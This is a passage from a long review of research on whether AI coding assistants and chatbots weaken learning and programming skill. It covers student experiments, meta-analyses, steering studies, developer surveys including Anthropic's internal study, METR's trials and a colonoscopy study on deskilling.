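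They liked the agent anyway, because it was fast and took little effort. "I didn't have to think at all," one wrote. Another rarely reviewed the changes, despite believing that this would be "detrimental in the long run". Even students who had used only the chatbot in the experiment wanted the agent for future tasks, rating it 3.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.7 for the chatbot and 1.9 for working without AI. They rated the option to switch between the two tools highest, at 4.1. One student saw the chatbot's value for learning but asked what the point was if AI could build the thing anyway.

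The preference was sensible, because the students were taking part for extra course credit and would never have to maintain zic-zac-zoe. Nobody had told them about the comprehension questions, and only 16% said they had expected to extend their program. Developers who know they will be responsible for a program next month have more reason to read it. Expecting to need the knowledge might make the gap smaller, as in Grinschgl and colleagues' third experiment.

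### What students remembered two days later

Like Shen and Tamkin, Balepur and colleagues tested people straight after the task. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested their participants again 48 hours later.

Their participants were much less experienced, mostly first-year students at the University of New South Wales who were taking or had just finished their first programming course. Each had 30 minutes to complete three short C programs by writing a missing function. The analysis covers 29 students who could use ChatGPT and 26 who could use Google with its AI features switched off.

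The ChatGPT group's code scored an average of 89% on automated tests, and the Google group's scored 69%. All the students then answered ten open-ended questions about the tasks without seeing their code, and answered them again online two days later. Three markers scored the answers without knowing which group each student was in.

| | ChatGPT group | Google group | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 89% | 69% | 1.24 |
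| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% | 0.71 |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% | 0.77 |

The ChatGPT users scored 12 points lower than the others within minutes and 13 points lower two days later. The gap was there from the start and barely grew, so the ChatGPT users had learned less to begin with, rather than learning as much and forgetting it faster.

The experiment provides much weaker evidence about whether the groups forget at the same rate, because each lost only a point or two. The first quiz probably also slowed forgetting by giving students practice at recall, and they knew a follow-up was coming. A surprise test a month later could have produced a different result.

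For one question, students had to write down a line of their own code. Right after the session, 85% of the Google group recalled a line accurately, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group. Two days later, the figures were 65% and 45%. Accurate recall fell more in the Google group, which had started higher. The share who could not recall anything stayed at 4% in the Google group and rose from 24% to 41% in the ChatGPT group.

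The ChatGPT users also reported less mental effort. Both groups found the later tasks harder than the first. On a nine-point scale, the Google group's average rating of its own mental effort rose from about 2.9 to 5.2, while the ChatGPT group's rose from 2.9 to 4.0. On average, the Google group said that 81% of the code they submitted was their own, compared with 45% for the ChatGPT group.

They also spent less time on the tasks, averaging about 16 minutes against the Google group's 24. Bergh and Vassar therefore cannot tell whether the Google group remembered more because it thought harder or because it spent longer with the material. They chose not to adjust for time, arguing that the tool itself had changed how long people took. The same argument counts against controlling for the quality of the first program in the zic-zac-zoe experiment, since the agent had changed that too.

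The time saved also makes Goedecke's argument about learning from more tasks look stronger than it did in the Anthropic trial. The ChatGPT group's immediate recall score was 77% of the Google group's, so it would need to do about 1.3 times as many tasks to learn as much, and at its speed it could have done nearly 1.5 times as many. But the quiz included some general programming concepts that students may already have known. If everyone would have scored 20% before the session, the Google group gained 33 percentage points and the ChatGPT group 21. The ChatGPT group would then need to do about 1.6 times as many tasks, slightly more than the time saved would allow. In a programming course, the teacher also sets the number of exercises, so a student who finishes early doesn't necessarily practise more.

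Neither experiment measured lasting skill. Each covered one session of short tasks, and its questions were mostly about code or problems the students had just seen. An experienced programmer may be able to fix a gap in comprehension quickly, since rereading one function takes a few minutes. The same gap is more worrying in a first-year student, who may have forgotten the code because they never worked out how to write it. Neither group of researchers gave the students a new problem to solve alone, so they could not tell which kind of gap they had found.

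Other experiments have found no loss. *It's Complicated* (2026) describes a study of 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 in which an AI code generator improved their work during practice but made no significant difference to their overall correctness on tests taken immediately afterward and a week later. In *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming* (2025), 18 graduate students added features to existing programs with and without GitHub Copilot. They worked faster and passed more tests with it, and understood the code about equally well either way. Eighteen people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Copilot also probably had less room to reduce comprehension in this study, because someone extending an existing program has to deal with a lot of code they didn't write, with or without Copilot.

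Differences in how people use the tools could explain some of the conflict. In the University of New South Wales experiment, 15 of the 29 ChatGPT users pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the answer. The other 14 wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. Bergh and Vassar had not planned for this split and did not compare how much the two sets of students remembered. Another student asked ChatGPT to act as a tutor, giving hints and questions instead of solutions. The conversation went in circles, and the student ran out of time on the second task. The researchers left this student out of the analysis because the student never reached the third task.

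## Students assigned to different ways of using AI

The Anthropic trial identified six patterns of AI use, but participants chose how to use it, so the trial couldn't show whether asking for explanations helps people learn or whether people who would have learned well anyway are more likely to ask. A few researchers have tested this by assigning students different ways of using AI, usually by giving them tools that behave differently or teaching them to ask for different things. Steering students away from finished answers seems to improve what they can later do on their own. The typical effect is small, and much smaller than some of the gaps between people who chose how to use AI themselves. Much of this evidence comes from subjects other than programming.

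### An average close to zero

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of people learning to program. Each compared the exam scores of learners who had worked with generative AI with those of learners who had not. Across 1,069 learners, the average effect was *g* = 0.14 in favour of AI, which is small and not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.47).

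That average mixes two kinds of exam. In three of the studies, students in the AI group could also use AI during the exam, and they scored far higher than the others (*g* = 0.76). Because they had this help, their scores don't measure learning. They may not be a good measure of how much the tool helps either, since Maier and colleagues judged all three studies to be at high or critical risk of bias. The relevant result for deskilling comes from the other seven studies, where everyone sat the exam without AI and the AI group scored about the same as the others (*g* = −0.06, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.24).

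An average of −0.06 could mean that AI did almost nothing to anyone. It could also mean that AI helped some students and harmed others. Suppose that delegation lowers a student's exam score by 0.5 standard deviations and deliberate use raises it by 0.4. If *p* is the share of students who delegate, the average effect on the class is

*p* × (−0.5) + (1 − *p*) × 0.4 = 0.4 − 0.9*p*.

If half the class delegates, the average is −0.05, almost exactly what Maier and colleagues found, even though AI affected every student. The average is −0.32 if four in five students delegate and +0.22 if one in five does, so the same tool would look harmful in one course and helpful in another.

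The studies' results differ by more than chance would explain. Maier and colleagues estimate that the true effects vary from study to study with a standard deviation of 0.5, several times the average effect. Whether the exam allowed AI accounts for about 45% of the variance, which leaves a standard deviation of roughly 0.37. If true effects on unaided exams followed a bell curve around −0.06 with that spread, AI would lower scores in about 56% of courses and raise them in the rest. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only eleven effect sizes.

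But Maier and colleagues did not record how the students used AI, so their meta-analysis cannot show that usage explains the disagreement. The studies also differed in their tools, their teaching and the age of their students, and several did not assign students at random. Their search for studies ended in December 2025, before most of the experiments below came out.

A pooled estimate covering more subjects is more favourable to AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) averaged 14 randomised experiments in fields from mathematics to medicine and found that AI raised scores on tests taken without AI by 0.19 standard deviations. Many experiments in this literature test AI tutors built for teaching rather than ordinary chatbots, which may explain some of the difference.

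### Tutors that hold back the answer

The simplest method of assigning how students use AI is to build it into the tool, as Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), the high school mathematics experiment described earlier. Some students in Turkish schools practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chat, while others used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions.

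Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* that students who had practised with the ordinary chat later did 17% worse than students who never had AI. Contractor and Reyes put the hint-giving version's advantage over the ordinary one at 0.18 standard deviations.

The researchers decided which students got which version, so the students' own study habits cannot explain the difference between the groups. That difference is good evidence that the tool's design affects learning, but it is less clear which part of the design is responsible. Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, point out that the modified version also made fewer errors. Students presumably learn less from practising with wrong solutions than with right ones, regardless of how much of the thinking they do themselves.

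The hint-giving tutor largely avoided the harm, but that doesn't mean students learned more with it than they would have without AI. The experiment gives students a reason to choose the tutor over an ordinary chatbot, though it offers little guidance on whether to use the tutor or work alone.

A team at Tsinghua University ran a similar comparison in programming and got a less tidy result. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a trial of the team's own learning platform in competitive programming, where people write short programs to solve puzzles and a website called an online judge runs each program against test cases. The team randomly assigned students to one of three assistants, all built on the same AI model:

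- an ordinary chat assistant, which could write complete solutions;
- a chat assistant told to act as a teacher and not to supply complete solutions;
- the AI Cosmos platform, which also withheld complete solutions but added a place to write, run and debug code together with the AI.

In each of two training sessions, students studied one problem with their assistant, attempted a second with help only if they needed it, and solved a third by themselves. They had to get full marks on all three to move on. A week later they took a contest-style test with two new problems.

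The AI Cosmos group averaged 68.0 out of 100, the ordinary chat group 61.5 and the teacher group 49.8. The teacher group scored about 12 points lower than the ordinary chat group, though it should have scored higher if withholding solutions were enough to make people learn. With 18 and 17 people in those groups, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 32 points lower to 9 points higher. The trial therefore can't show that the teacher was worse than ordinary chat, but it gives some reason to doubt that the teacher was much better.

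The beginners may have got stuck. Among students on the easier of two study tracks, those with the teacher scored 22 points lower on the final test than on the pre-training test. The two tests had different problems and the groups were tiny, so the drop doesn't prove that anyone lost skill. But it is consistent with the experience of the student in Bergh and Vassar's experiment who asked ChatGPT for hints and kept ending up back where they started.

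The AI Cosmos group had the same ban on complete solutions as the teacher group and scored 18 points higher, a difference just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.09). Two experts who did not know which assistant each student had used also graded how well the programs implemented the intended algorithm. By that measure, the AI Cosmos group mastered an average of 1.11 of the two problems and the teacher group 0.50, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.024). Withholding answers may have helped the AI Cosmos group because these students ran and repaired their own code, as Shen and Tamkin's account of errors would predict. But the three groups' test scores did not differ significantly overall (*p* = 0.20), and the team that built the platform also designed the test.

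Some features of the trial would have hidden any harm from the ordinary chat. Everyone had to solve a problem alone in each session, so even students who delegated the first problem to the AI got some unaided practice. The analysis covers only 54 of the 140 recruits. Some of the others already knew the material, but some dropped out, and a tutor that does not give solutions may lose different students than a chatbot that does. No group worked without AI, and the team acknowledges that some final submissions may partly reflect code from the assistant. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what the students could do unaided.

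The team also ran a trial with 111 students preparing for a bar exam. Students whose chatbot was told to act as a teacher gained, on average, only 2.8 points more than those who used ordinary chat, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Teaching students to ask differently

Most programmers will keep using ordinary assistants that write whatever they are asked to. For them, it matters more whether people can learn to use such a tool deliberately, and whether they learn more when they do.

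Xiao and colleagues tested this in an introductory programming course at the University of Toronto Mississauga. They taught students to write "learning-oriented prompts", asking the AI to help them understand. To get full marks for a prompt, students had to tell the AI to act as a tutor, state their level, describe the problem, say where they were stuck, tell the AI what not to reveal, and ask for a particular kind of teaching, such as step-by-step hints.

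The researchers randomly assigned students to one of four lessons in week 8 of the course. The shortest was a two-sentence reminder to use AI as a tutor, not a shortcut. In the longest, students assembled and wrote prompts piece by piece, with automatic feedback. Students wrote prompts for invented scenarios before the lesson, right after it, and about six weeks later at the end of their final exam.

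| Lesson | Typical time | Prompt score gain at once | Gain after six weeks | Final exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence reminder | 1 min | 8 points | 6 points | 67.2% |
| Reading worked examples | 3 min | 39 points | 15 points | 70.8% |
| Choosing the parts of a prompt | 11 min | 45 points | 17 points | 69.1% |
| Choosing and writing the parts | 37 min | 51 points | 24 points | 71.0% |

The lessons clearly changed the prompts students could write when asked for a good one. They made no significant difference to results on the final exam, which students took in person, under supervision and without AI (*p* = 0.339).

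This is weak evidence that deliberate use doesn't help, because nobody observed how the students used AI between the lesson and the exam. Students who know how to write a six-part prompt can still just paste their homework into the AI. On average, the students reported prompting AI for learning more than once a week, and those who got the one-minute reminder reported doing so at least as often as the others.

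Even a real benefit could have been too diluted to see. Suppose that the longest lesson turned one student in five from delegation to deliberate use, and that the change was worth ten exam points to each of them. The group's average would rise by

0.2 × 10 = 2 points.

The results rule out differences between lessons of more than about 7.6 points, but not one of 2. The comparison group had also received a short version of the same advice, and only 431 of the 1,024 students originally assigned completed every stage. (The dropout rate was about the same for all four lessons.)

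Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including Bastani's, that randomly assigned people to different ways of using the same AI tool. Steering how people used the tool improved later test scores in four of the six. Gallegos gave students written guidance, which raised scores by 0.22 standard deviations. Kreijkes and colleagues required students to take notes, which raised them by 0.13 to 0.14. Hou and colleagues took students through a structured sequence of prompts and found a gain of 0.78.

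The other two experiments found no gain. Bassner and colleagues built a tutor that supported students step by step, but students who used it learned about as much as those who used ChatGPT. Franco and colleagues gave students written guidance that led them to paste fewer questions into the AI but did not raise their exam scores. That result is more discouraging than Xiao and colleagues' null result, because Franco and colleagues' students did change their behaviour. Still, students who stop pasting whole questions may retype them instead, or ask for an explanation and then skim it.

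Most of the positive effects are small, around 0.2 standard deviations. In the Anthropic trial, the high-scoring and low-scoring patterns of use were about 37 points apart, or roughly 1.8 standard deviations. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because steering doesn't change the habits of students who ignore the advice or were already asking for explanations. If steering changes how half of a group uses the tool and raises the group's average by 0.2, the effect on those who changed is about 0.4. That is worth having, but still less than a quarter of the gap between the self-chosen patterns.

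These experiments therefore support the claim that steering students towards doing the thinking themselves often improves their later unaided work. They do not show that a programmer who switches from delegation to deliberate use will score anywhere near 37 points higher on a quiz.

### When researchers assign access and students choose the use

Lehmann and colleagues studied people learning to code, so their research is closer to the experience of programmers than most of the experiments above. In two laboratory experiments, they gave randomly chosen participants access to a chatbot during learning. They registered their main predictions in advance and paid participants according to performance. Participants in the first experiment could not copy text to or from the chatbot. The second was identical except that everyone could copy and paste.

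Access to the chatbot had no significant effect on overall learning in either experiment. The researchers then looked at how participants had used the chatbot, and considered separately how many topics each person covered and how well they understood each one. People who had the chatbot do some of the work, such as solving exercises, covered more topics but understood each less well. People who asked for explanations understood each topic better but did not cover more topics.

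This is another way for a zero to hide real effects, and here they can cancel out within one person. Someone who covers 25% more topics and understands each 20% less well ends up exactly where they started, if learning is roughly the product of the two:

1.25 × 0.8 = 1.

Goedecke's argument that AI users can make up for shallower learning by doing more tasks depends on the same trade-off.

Only the overall result comes from random assignment, and the researchers call their analysis of usage exploratory. They also found that AI helped students who already knew more and harmed those who knew less. As in the Anthropic trial, the stronger students may have been the ones who asked for explanations.

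Their field study gives stronger evidence of causation than this comparison, though it has a different weakness. It followed 113 students in two graduate courses at a Dutch university in spring 2023 as they did weekly Python homework. To estimate who had used ChatGPT, the researchers had it answer each homework question 50 times and measured how similar each student's code was to the closest of those answers. They then used changes in ChatGPT's availability as a natural experiment, because an outage stops weak and strong students alike from using it. They found that submitting ChatGPT's solutions led to worse learning in the long run.

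However, the researchers measured learning by the students' grades on later homework, which they did at home, where ChatGPT was usually available. The average grade was 95%. The researchers adjusted for how closely each answer resembled ChatGPT's, but that is not equivalent to testing students without AI.

Contractor and Reyes did test students without AI, though their study involved essays rather than code. They gave 211 Middlebury College undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A random half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. Everyone took a test without AI right afterwards, and about a week later took another test and wrote another essay, again without AI.

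Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the immediate test than those without it, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they scored 3.9 points higher than the other group's average of 50.0%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.068). Cheating may account for some of the immediate gain, because students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during that test. Leaving out those who admitted it cuts the effect from 0.28 standard deviations to 0.15. Nobody reported cheating or was caught on the later test, so its result is probably more trustworthy.

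Time is one likely reason AI helped here and not in the Anthropic trial. Nearly all the students used the full 35 minutes, so those with ChatGPT had little to gain by rushing, and they spent more of their time reading and searching and less of it writing. Shen and Tamkin's participants were under pressure to hurry, and the ChatGPT users in Bergh and Vassar's experiment stopped well before the others. Strömberg and colleagues, whom Contractor and Reyes cite, similarly found that exam losses among Chinese secondary students were concentrated among AI users who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who took as long as students without AI scored the same as those students. But the students chose their own pace, so those who hurried may also have been less interested.

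Contractor and Reyes had an assistant read the ChatGPT logs and sort the AI users by what they had asked for. The table compares each group's test scores with those of students without access to AI, in standard deviations.

| How students used ChatGPT | Students | Immediate test | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| For explanations and feedback | 46 | +0.34 | +0.24 |
| For explanations and to do some of the work | 20 | +0.58 | +0.28 |
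| To do the work for them | 7 | +0.29 | −0.24 |

The claim that learning gains fade when AI does the writing comes from the last row, which describes seven people. The 95% confidence interval for their score a week later runs from about −1.0 to +0.5, so they could have done far worse than students without AI or considerably better. The middle row counts against the view that all delegation harms learning, since people who had ChatGPT do part of the work did best on the immediate test.

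The seven students' essays showed a sharper contrast. Graders rated their first essays 1.50 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but rated the essays they wrote unaided a week later slightly below the others' (−0.14). This illustrates borrowed skill well, but it mostly shows that ChatGPT wrote the first essays. To tell whether delegation made these students worse writers or left them with less knowledge, we would need to know how they would have done if they hadn't delegated.

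Contractor and Reyes call the comparison of user types descriptive, and their random assignment supports only the claim that access helped on average. The same students might have gained less by delegating, but this is a guess supported mainly by the steering experiments.

### The people who ignored the AI

An experiment on fractions gives the clearest sign that self-selection matters. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited adults online to solve a series of problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had the solution to each problem, so a participant could type "answer?" and get it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

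Their first attempt ran into a selection problem of its own. To exclude people who could not do fractions at all, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. That removed weak participants from the control group but not from the AI group, where people could pass by copying answers. The estimated harm was *d* = −0.45. In a second experiment, they screened everyone with a short test beforehand, and the estimate fell to −0.20. (The −0.42 mentioned earlier comes from their experiment on reading comprehension.)

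The second experiment is the more reliable one for fractions. Its 585 participants solved three easy problems alone, then 11 more with or without AI, and finally three alone. On the last three, the AI group averaged 71% and the control group 77%. The researchers assigned AI access at random, so this is good evidence that access caused some harm.

They then asked the AI group how they had used the assistant.

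| Group | People | Score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly took direct answers | 189 | 65% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% |
| Had AI but said they did not use it | 37 | 89% |
| Control group, no AI available | 277 | 77% |

The 89% deserves more attention than it gets in most summaries, which compare the 65% with the 76% and conclude that taking answers harms people and asking for hints does not. The people who scored 89% solved the practice problems without AI, as the control group did, yet scored 12 points higher. AI can hardly have caused that difference. The most natural explanation is that people who ignore an available source of answers are better at fractions, or try harder, than the average participant.

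Liu and colleagues note that the groups had similar scores on the first three problems, which suggests that they began with similar ability. The people who later asked for hints had done slightly worse than those who later took answers (about 71% and 76%), which counts against the idea that hint-takers were simply better at fractions. But the people who ignored the AI had scored about the same as the control group on these problems (about 78% and 76%). Three easy problems evidently didn't reveal whatever set that group apart, and might not have revealed a difference between hint-takers and answer-takers either.

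A difference in effort is a plausible explanation for the gap. Participants earned the same however many problems they solved, and they could skip any problem. On the final three problems, those who had taken answers skipped 13% and those who had taken hints skipped 5%, so skipping accounts for about eight of the 11 points between them. Getting used to instant answers may have made people less willing to persist, as Liu and colleagues argue. Alternatively, people who wanted to finish quickly may have taken answers while they could, then skipped problems when answers were no longer available.

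The experiment does allow a better estimate of the harm to people who used the AI. Because of the random assignment, about 12% of the control group should also be people who would have ignored it, and they should have averaged about 89%. The rest of the control group must then have averaged

(77 − 0.12 × 89) / 0.88 ≈ 75%.

The people who did use the AI, whether for answers or hints, averaged

(189 × 65 + 82 × 76) / 271 ≈ 68%.

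Using the AI therefore lowered scores by about seven points on average, but how that loss divides between the two kinds of user is unknown. The usual reading is that answer-takers and hint-takers would both have scored 75% without AI, so taking answers lowered scores by ten points and asking for hints had no effect. But if the AI lowered everyone's score by the same seven points, answer-takers would have scored 72% without it and hint-takers 83%, and the whole gap between them would have existed anyway. A difference that large between two kinds of people is plausible, since those who ignored the AI scored about 14 points higher than the rest of the control group seems to have done.

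The truth is probably between these two extremes. Liu and colleagues found a gap of 0.30 standard deviations between hint-takers and answer-takers, and most of the successful steering experiments, in which researchers chose how students used AI, found effects of around 0.2. So some of the gap is probably a real effect of taking answers, but the fractions data alone can't show how much.

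## What is known about loss of skill in experienced developers

The experiments described so far tested students, or programmers learning something new, so they provide little evidence about a developer with ten years' practice who now has an agent do most of the debugging. Nobody appears to have published a study that tests how experienced programmers perform without AI before and after long use of it, or after a familiar AI tool is taken away. Michels and colleagues reviewed the evidence on skill atrophy in August 2026 and counted at least three empirical studies, but one is the Anthropic trial, which measured learning rather than loss of skill.

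Experienced developers have often commented on their own skills, and researchers have asked them how their work has changed. The closest available tests of ability after months of AI use studied doctors and lawyers rather than developers.

### Anthropic's study of its own engineers

The fullest account is *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), published in December 2025 by the company that makes the coding assistant Claude Code. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff using Claude Code in February and August of that year.

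Staff estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. These are guesses, but merged pull requests (proposed code changes that a team accepts) per engineer per day also rose 67% when the company adopted Claude Code. The transcripts show that people intervened less. In a typical session, the longest run of actions Claude Code took without human input rose from about 10 in February to about 21 in August. The share of sessions spent on new features rose from 14% to 37%.

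Debugging was the most common daily use of Claude, at 55% of staff, and 42% used it daily to understand existing code. Checking AI-written code requires both skills, and the AI users in Shen and Tamkin's trial fell furthest behind in debugging. But more than half of the staff said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. They did the rest alongside Claude and checked its output, so they were still getting some practice.

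Several interviewees worried about what they no longer learned in the course of their work. One explained that people who debug a hard problem themselves read a lot of irrelevant code and documentation, which helps them understand the system, whereas Claude takes them straight to the fault. Another used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall them in conversation, but now has to ask the AI. These two were describing things they had never learned rather than skills they had lost. A third did describe losing skills: "I am for sure atrophying in my skills as a software engineer." This engineer wasn't troubled, expecting the skills to come back if needed.

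Anthropic calls the main worry the "paradox of supervision": using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes the coding skills that heavy use may weaken. One engineer cared less about being able to do the work without AI than about being able to use it safely. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", with a flaw that only someone experienced would have noticed.

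Bainbridge's irony of automation, applied to code, is that developers who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to supervise it. This assumes that supervising AI does not itself keep those skills in practice, which is less certain for programmers than it was for plant operators. Bainbridge's operators watched instruments, while a developer who reviews an agent's changes carefully spends the day reading code and looking for faults. That work should preserve the ability to read code. It probably does less to preserve the ability to trace a failure from a vague symptom, because the agent does the tracing. Anthropic did not test either ability.

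Other engineers were not worried. One said that trying out ideas faster had sped up their learning, and another had lost only minor skills, such as making charts. A senior engineer who had learned to program "the hard way" felt safe because they mostly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like. The same engineer thought that a junior would need deliberate effort to keep improving. Some engineers occasionally solved a problem without Claude to maintain their skills. Anthropic does not say how many people held each view, so it is unclear which views were common.

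The respondents to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* were not a random sample. About half answered posts on internal message channels, and the rest replied to direct messages from researchers, which had a 31% response rate. They were also not anonymous, because the first question was a request for their name. Employees answering under their own names had a reason to exaggerate the benefits of their company's product, but little reason to invent doubts about it. Their admissions of fading skill, though still impressions, are therefore more credible than their productivity estimates.

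### What developers elsewhere have reported since

In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 95 professional engineers who used AI assistants twice, in October 2024 and six months later. In the second survey, 82% of respondents said they spent less time writing code because of AI. Over the six months, their work also shifted from creating software towards checking it. Vella and Blincoe suggest the name "supervisory engineering work" for directing AI and evaluating and correcting its output.

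Less time writing code means less practice, which is a precondition for skill decay but not evidence of it. Vella and Blincoe also asked about effects on skill in their questionnaires, but they do not report the answers in this paper. Their surveys predate the widespread use of coding agents, so practice has probably fallen further since.

*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) surveyed 48 people who had programmed with AI, 33 of them software engineers, between June and September 2026. They rated how far they agreed with 26 statements about their programming, once for working with AI and once for working without it. The table gives some of the average ratings, where 5 means strong agreement.

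| Statement | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Searches documentation or forums | 4.19 | 2.46 |
| Steps through code with a debugger | 3.92 | 2.69 |
| Has control over the design | 4.54 | 3.38 |
| Breaks large problems into parts first | 4.23 | 3.67 |
| Finds and fixes bugs | 4.15 | 4.04 |
| Writes large blocks of original code | 3.44 | 3.52 |

The first four differences are statistically significant and suggest that people get less practice at investigating faults and planning solutions. Taken literally, the last row means that people write as much original code from scratch with AI as without it, which is hard to reconcile with Vella and Blincoe's 82%. Some respondents presumably counted code that the AI wrote for them as their own. The same ambiguity could explain why fixing bugs barely changed while use of the debugger fell sharply. If "I fix bugs" includes telling an agent to fix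 them, the rating doesn't measure how much practice developers get at fixing bugs themselves.

People with at least five years' experience rated working with AI an average of 0.64 points less favourably than working without it, compared with 0.10 points among the less experienced. The more experienced group may have given up more hands-on work, or they may remember the old way of working more fondly. Nine other people who had never programmed with AI expected a drop of 1.27 points, while users reported a drop of 0.48, so ratings like these evidently depend partly on attitude.

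The most quotable figure comes from Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, who surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh in June. Asked which people-related problems they had experienced because of AI-generated code, 64.2% ticked skill degradation. Exactly the same share said that AI had significantly helped them learn new concepts or technologies. Since 64.2% of 137 is 88 people, at least

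88 + 88 − 137 = 39

people must have given both answers. They need not have been contradicting themselves, because someone can pick up a new framework while getting rusty at debugging. But the tick-box did not ask whether the respondent's own skills had declined or a colleague's. Far fewer people raised the subject unprompted: when Jahan and colleagues asked for an example of a problem AI had caused in a project, 16 of the 109 who gave one described over-reliance on it. Nor were these mainly veterans, since about two-thirds had five years' experience or less.

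In follow-up interviews in September, a developer with only one or two years' experience said that "my level of human thinking has dropped a lot" and that they sometimes submitted AI-written code without reviewing it properly. Another developer, with more than ten years' experience, described researching an unfamiliar technology and building a small project with it before giving any of the work to AI. Nineteen of the 20 interviewees said they tried to understand unfamiliar work before delegating it.

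### Why self-reports cannot establish a change in ability

Developers who always use AI have few chances to find out what they can still do without it. Someone who has not debugged alone for a year has to guess how well they would do now and remember how well they used to do. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026), a study of professional writers, points out that professionals may not know how far their skills have decayed and often play down the decay they do notice.

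Developers can underestimate or overestimate how much skill they have lost. Those who get good results with AI may wrongly credit their own skill. Others may find unaided work slow and tedious and conclude that they have got worse at it, when they have only got used to working faster with AI.

In an early 2025 experiment by METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, experienced open-source programmers estimated that AI had cut the time their tasks took by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. A gradual change in ability over years must be harder for developers to judge than the speed of work they have just done.

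*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch between developers' behavior and their perceptions. The study used two years of activity logs from the code editors of 800 developers, half of whom used AI. The AI users wrote more code, deleted more of it, and switched context more often. Yet 62 professionals surveyed on the same topics perceived little change in anything but their productivity. The comparison is loose because the survey respondents were not the developers in the logs. The logs also cannot show whether developers lost skill, since they record behavior rather than ability.

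Even when developers accurately report struggling to repair a module, they may be struggling because they do not understand that code well, not because they have lost skill. Jahan and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents' answers do not establish any measurable change in ability, and neither do the answers in the other surveys.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025. It paid 57 experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects and randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. By February 2026, METR considered the results unreliable, mainly because more developers were declining to take part if it meant doing half of their work without AI (METR, 2026). Many people have since taken this reluctance as evidence of dependence on AI.

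Some of the developers who did take part avoided working without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done that way. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after becoming "more used to taking an Uber".

The Next Web described developers who "refuse to work without AI" and a dependency that "has outpaced the evidence". METR itself gives a milder account. It thinks the problem affected a minority of developers and tasks, and that cutting developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. A developer who would write code by hand at the old rate might reasonably decline to do it at the new one.

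METR's difficulty is good evidence that many developers strongly prefer to work with AI. We can learn almost nothing from it about whether they have lost skill, because METR did not test anyone's skills, and people who can do a task by hand still have a reason to avoid it if it takes much longer. One participant, for example, avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

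The experiment does point to a problem with measuring productivity, however. Researchers measure how much time AI saves relative to how fast the same developers work without it, so a loss of unaided skill would make the tool look better. Suppose that a task takes someone 100 minutes with or without AI. If a year of disuse slows their unaided work to 120 minutes and nothing else changes, AI will appear to save

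(120 − 100) / 120 ≈ 17%

of their time, although the tool is no better than before. METR's estimate went from a 19% slowdown in early 2025 to an 18% speedup among the ten developers who returned for the second experiment. Better tools are a much more likely explanation than fading skill, but a comparison of work with and without AI cannot separate the two.

Developers' reluctance to work without AI also makes it harder to study skill decay properly. A control group would have to give up AI for months, and the people who relied on it most would probably be the first to refuse. It would be much easier to persuade developers to take a one-afternoon test without AI and repeat it a year later, but without a control group, nobody could be sure that AI had caused any decline.

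### Endoscopists after three months with AI

The Polish colonoscopy study mentioned earlier has this weakness. Commentators have nevertheless cited it alongside the fears of Anthropic's engineers, as a column in Deseret News (2025) did. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published the study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Four centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. After that, the examination date determined whether doctors used the system, so they still did some colonoscopies without it. The table shows how often they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

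| Examinations | Number | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The date determined whether doctors used the AI, so they could not save it for their hardest cases. But all four centres introduced the system, so there was no centre without it for comparison. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested workload as another possible cause. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the first period and the second, and doctors who are tired or rushed may miss more.

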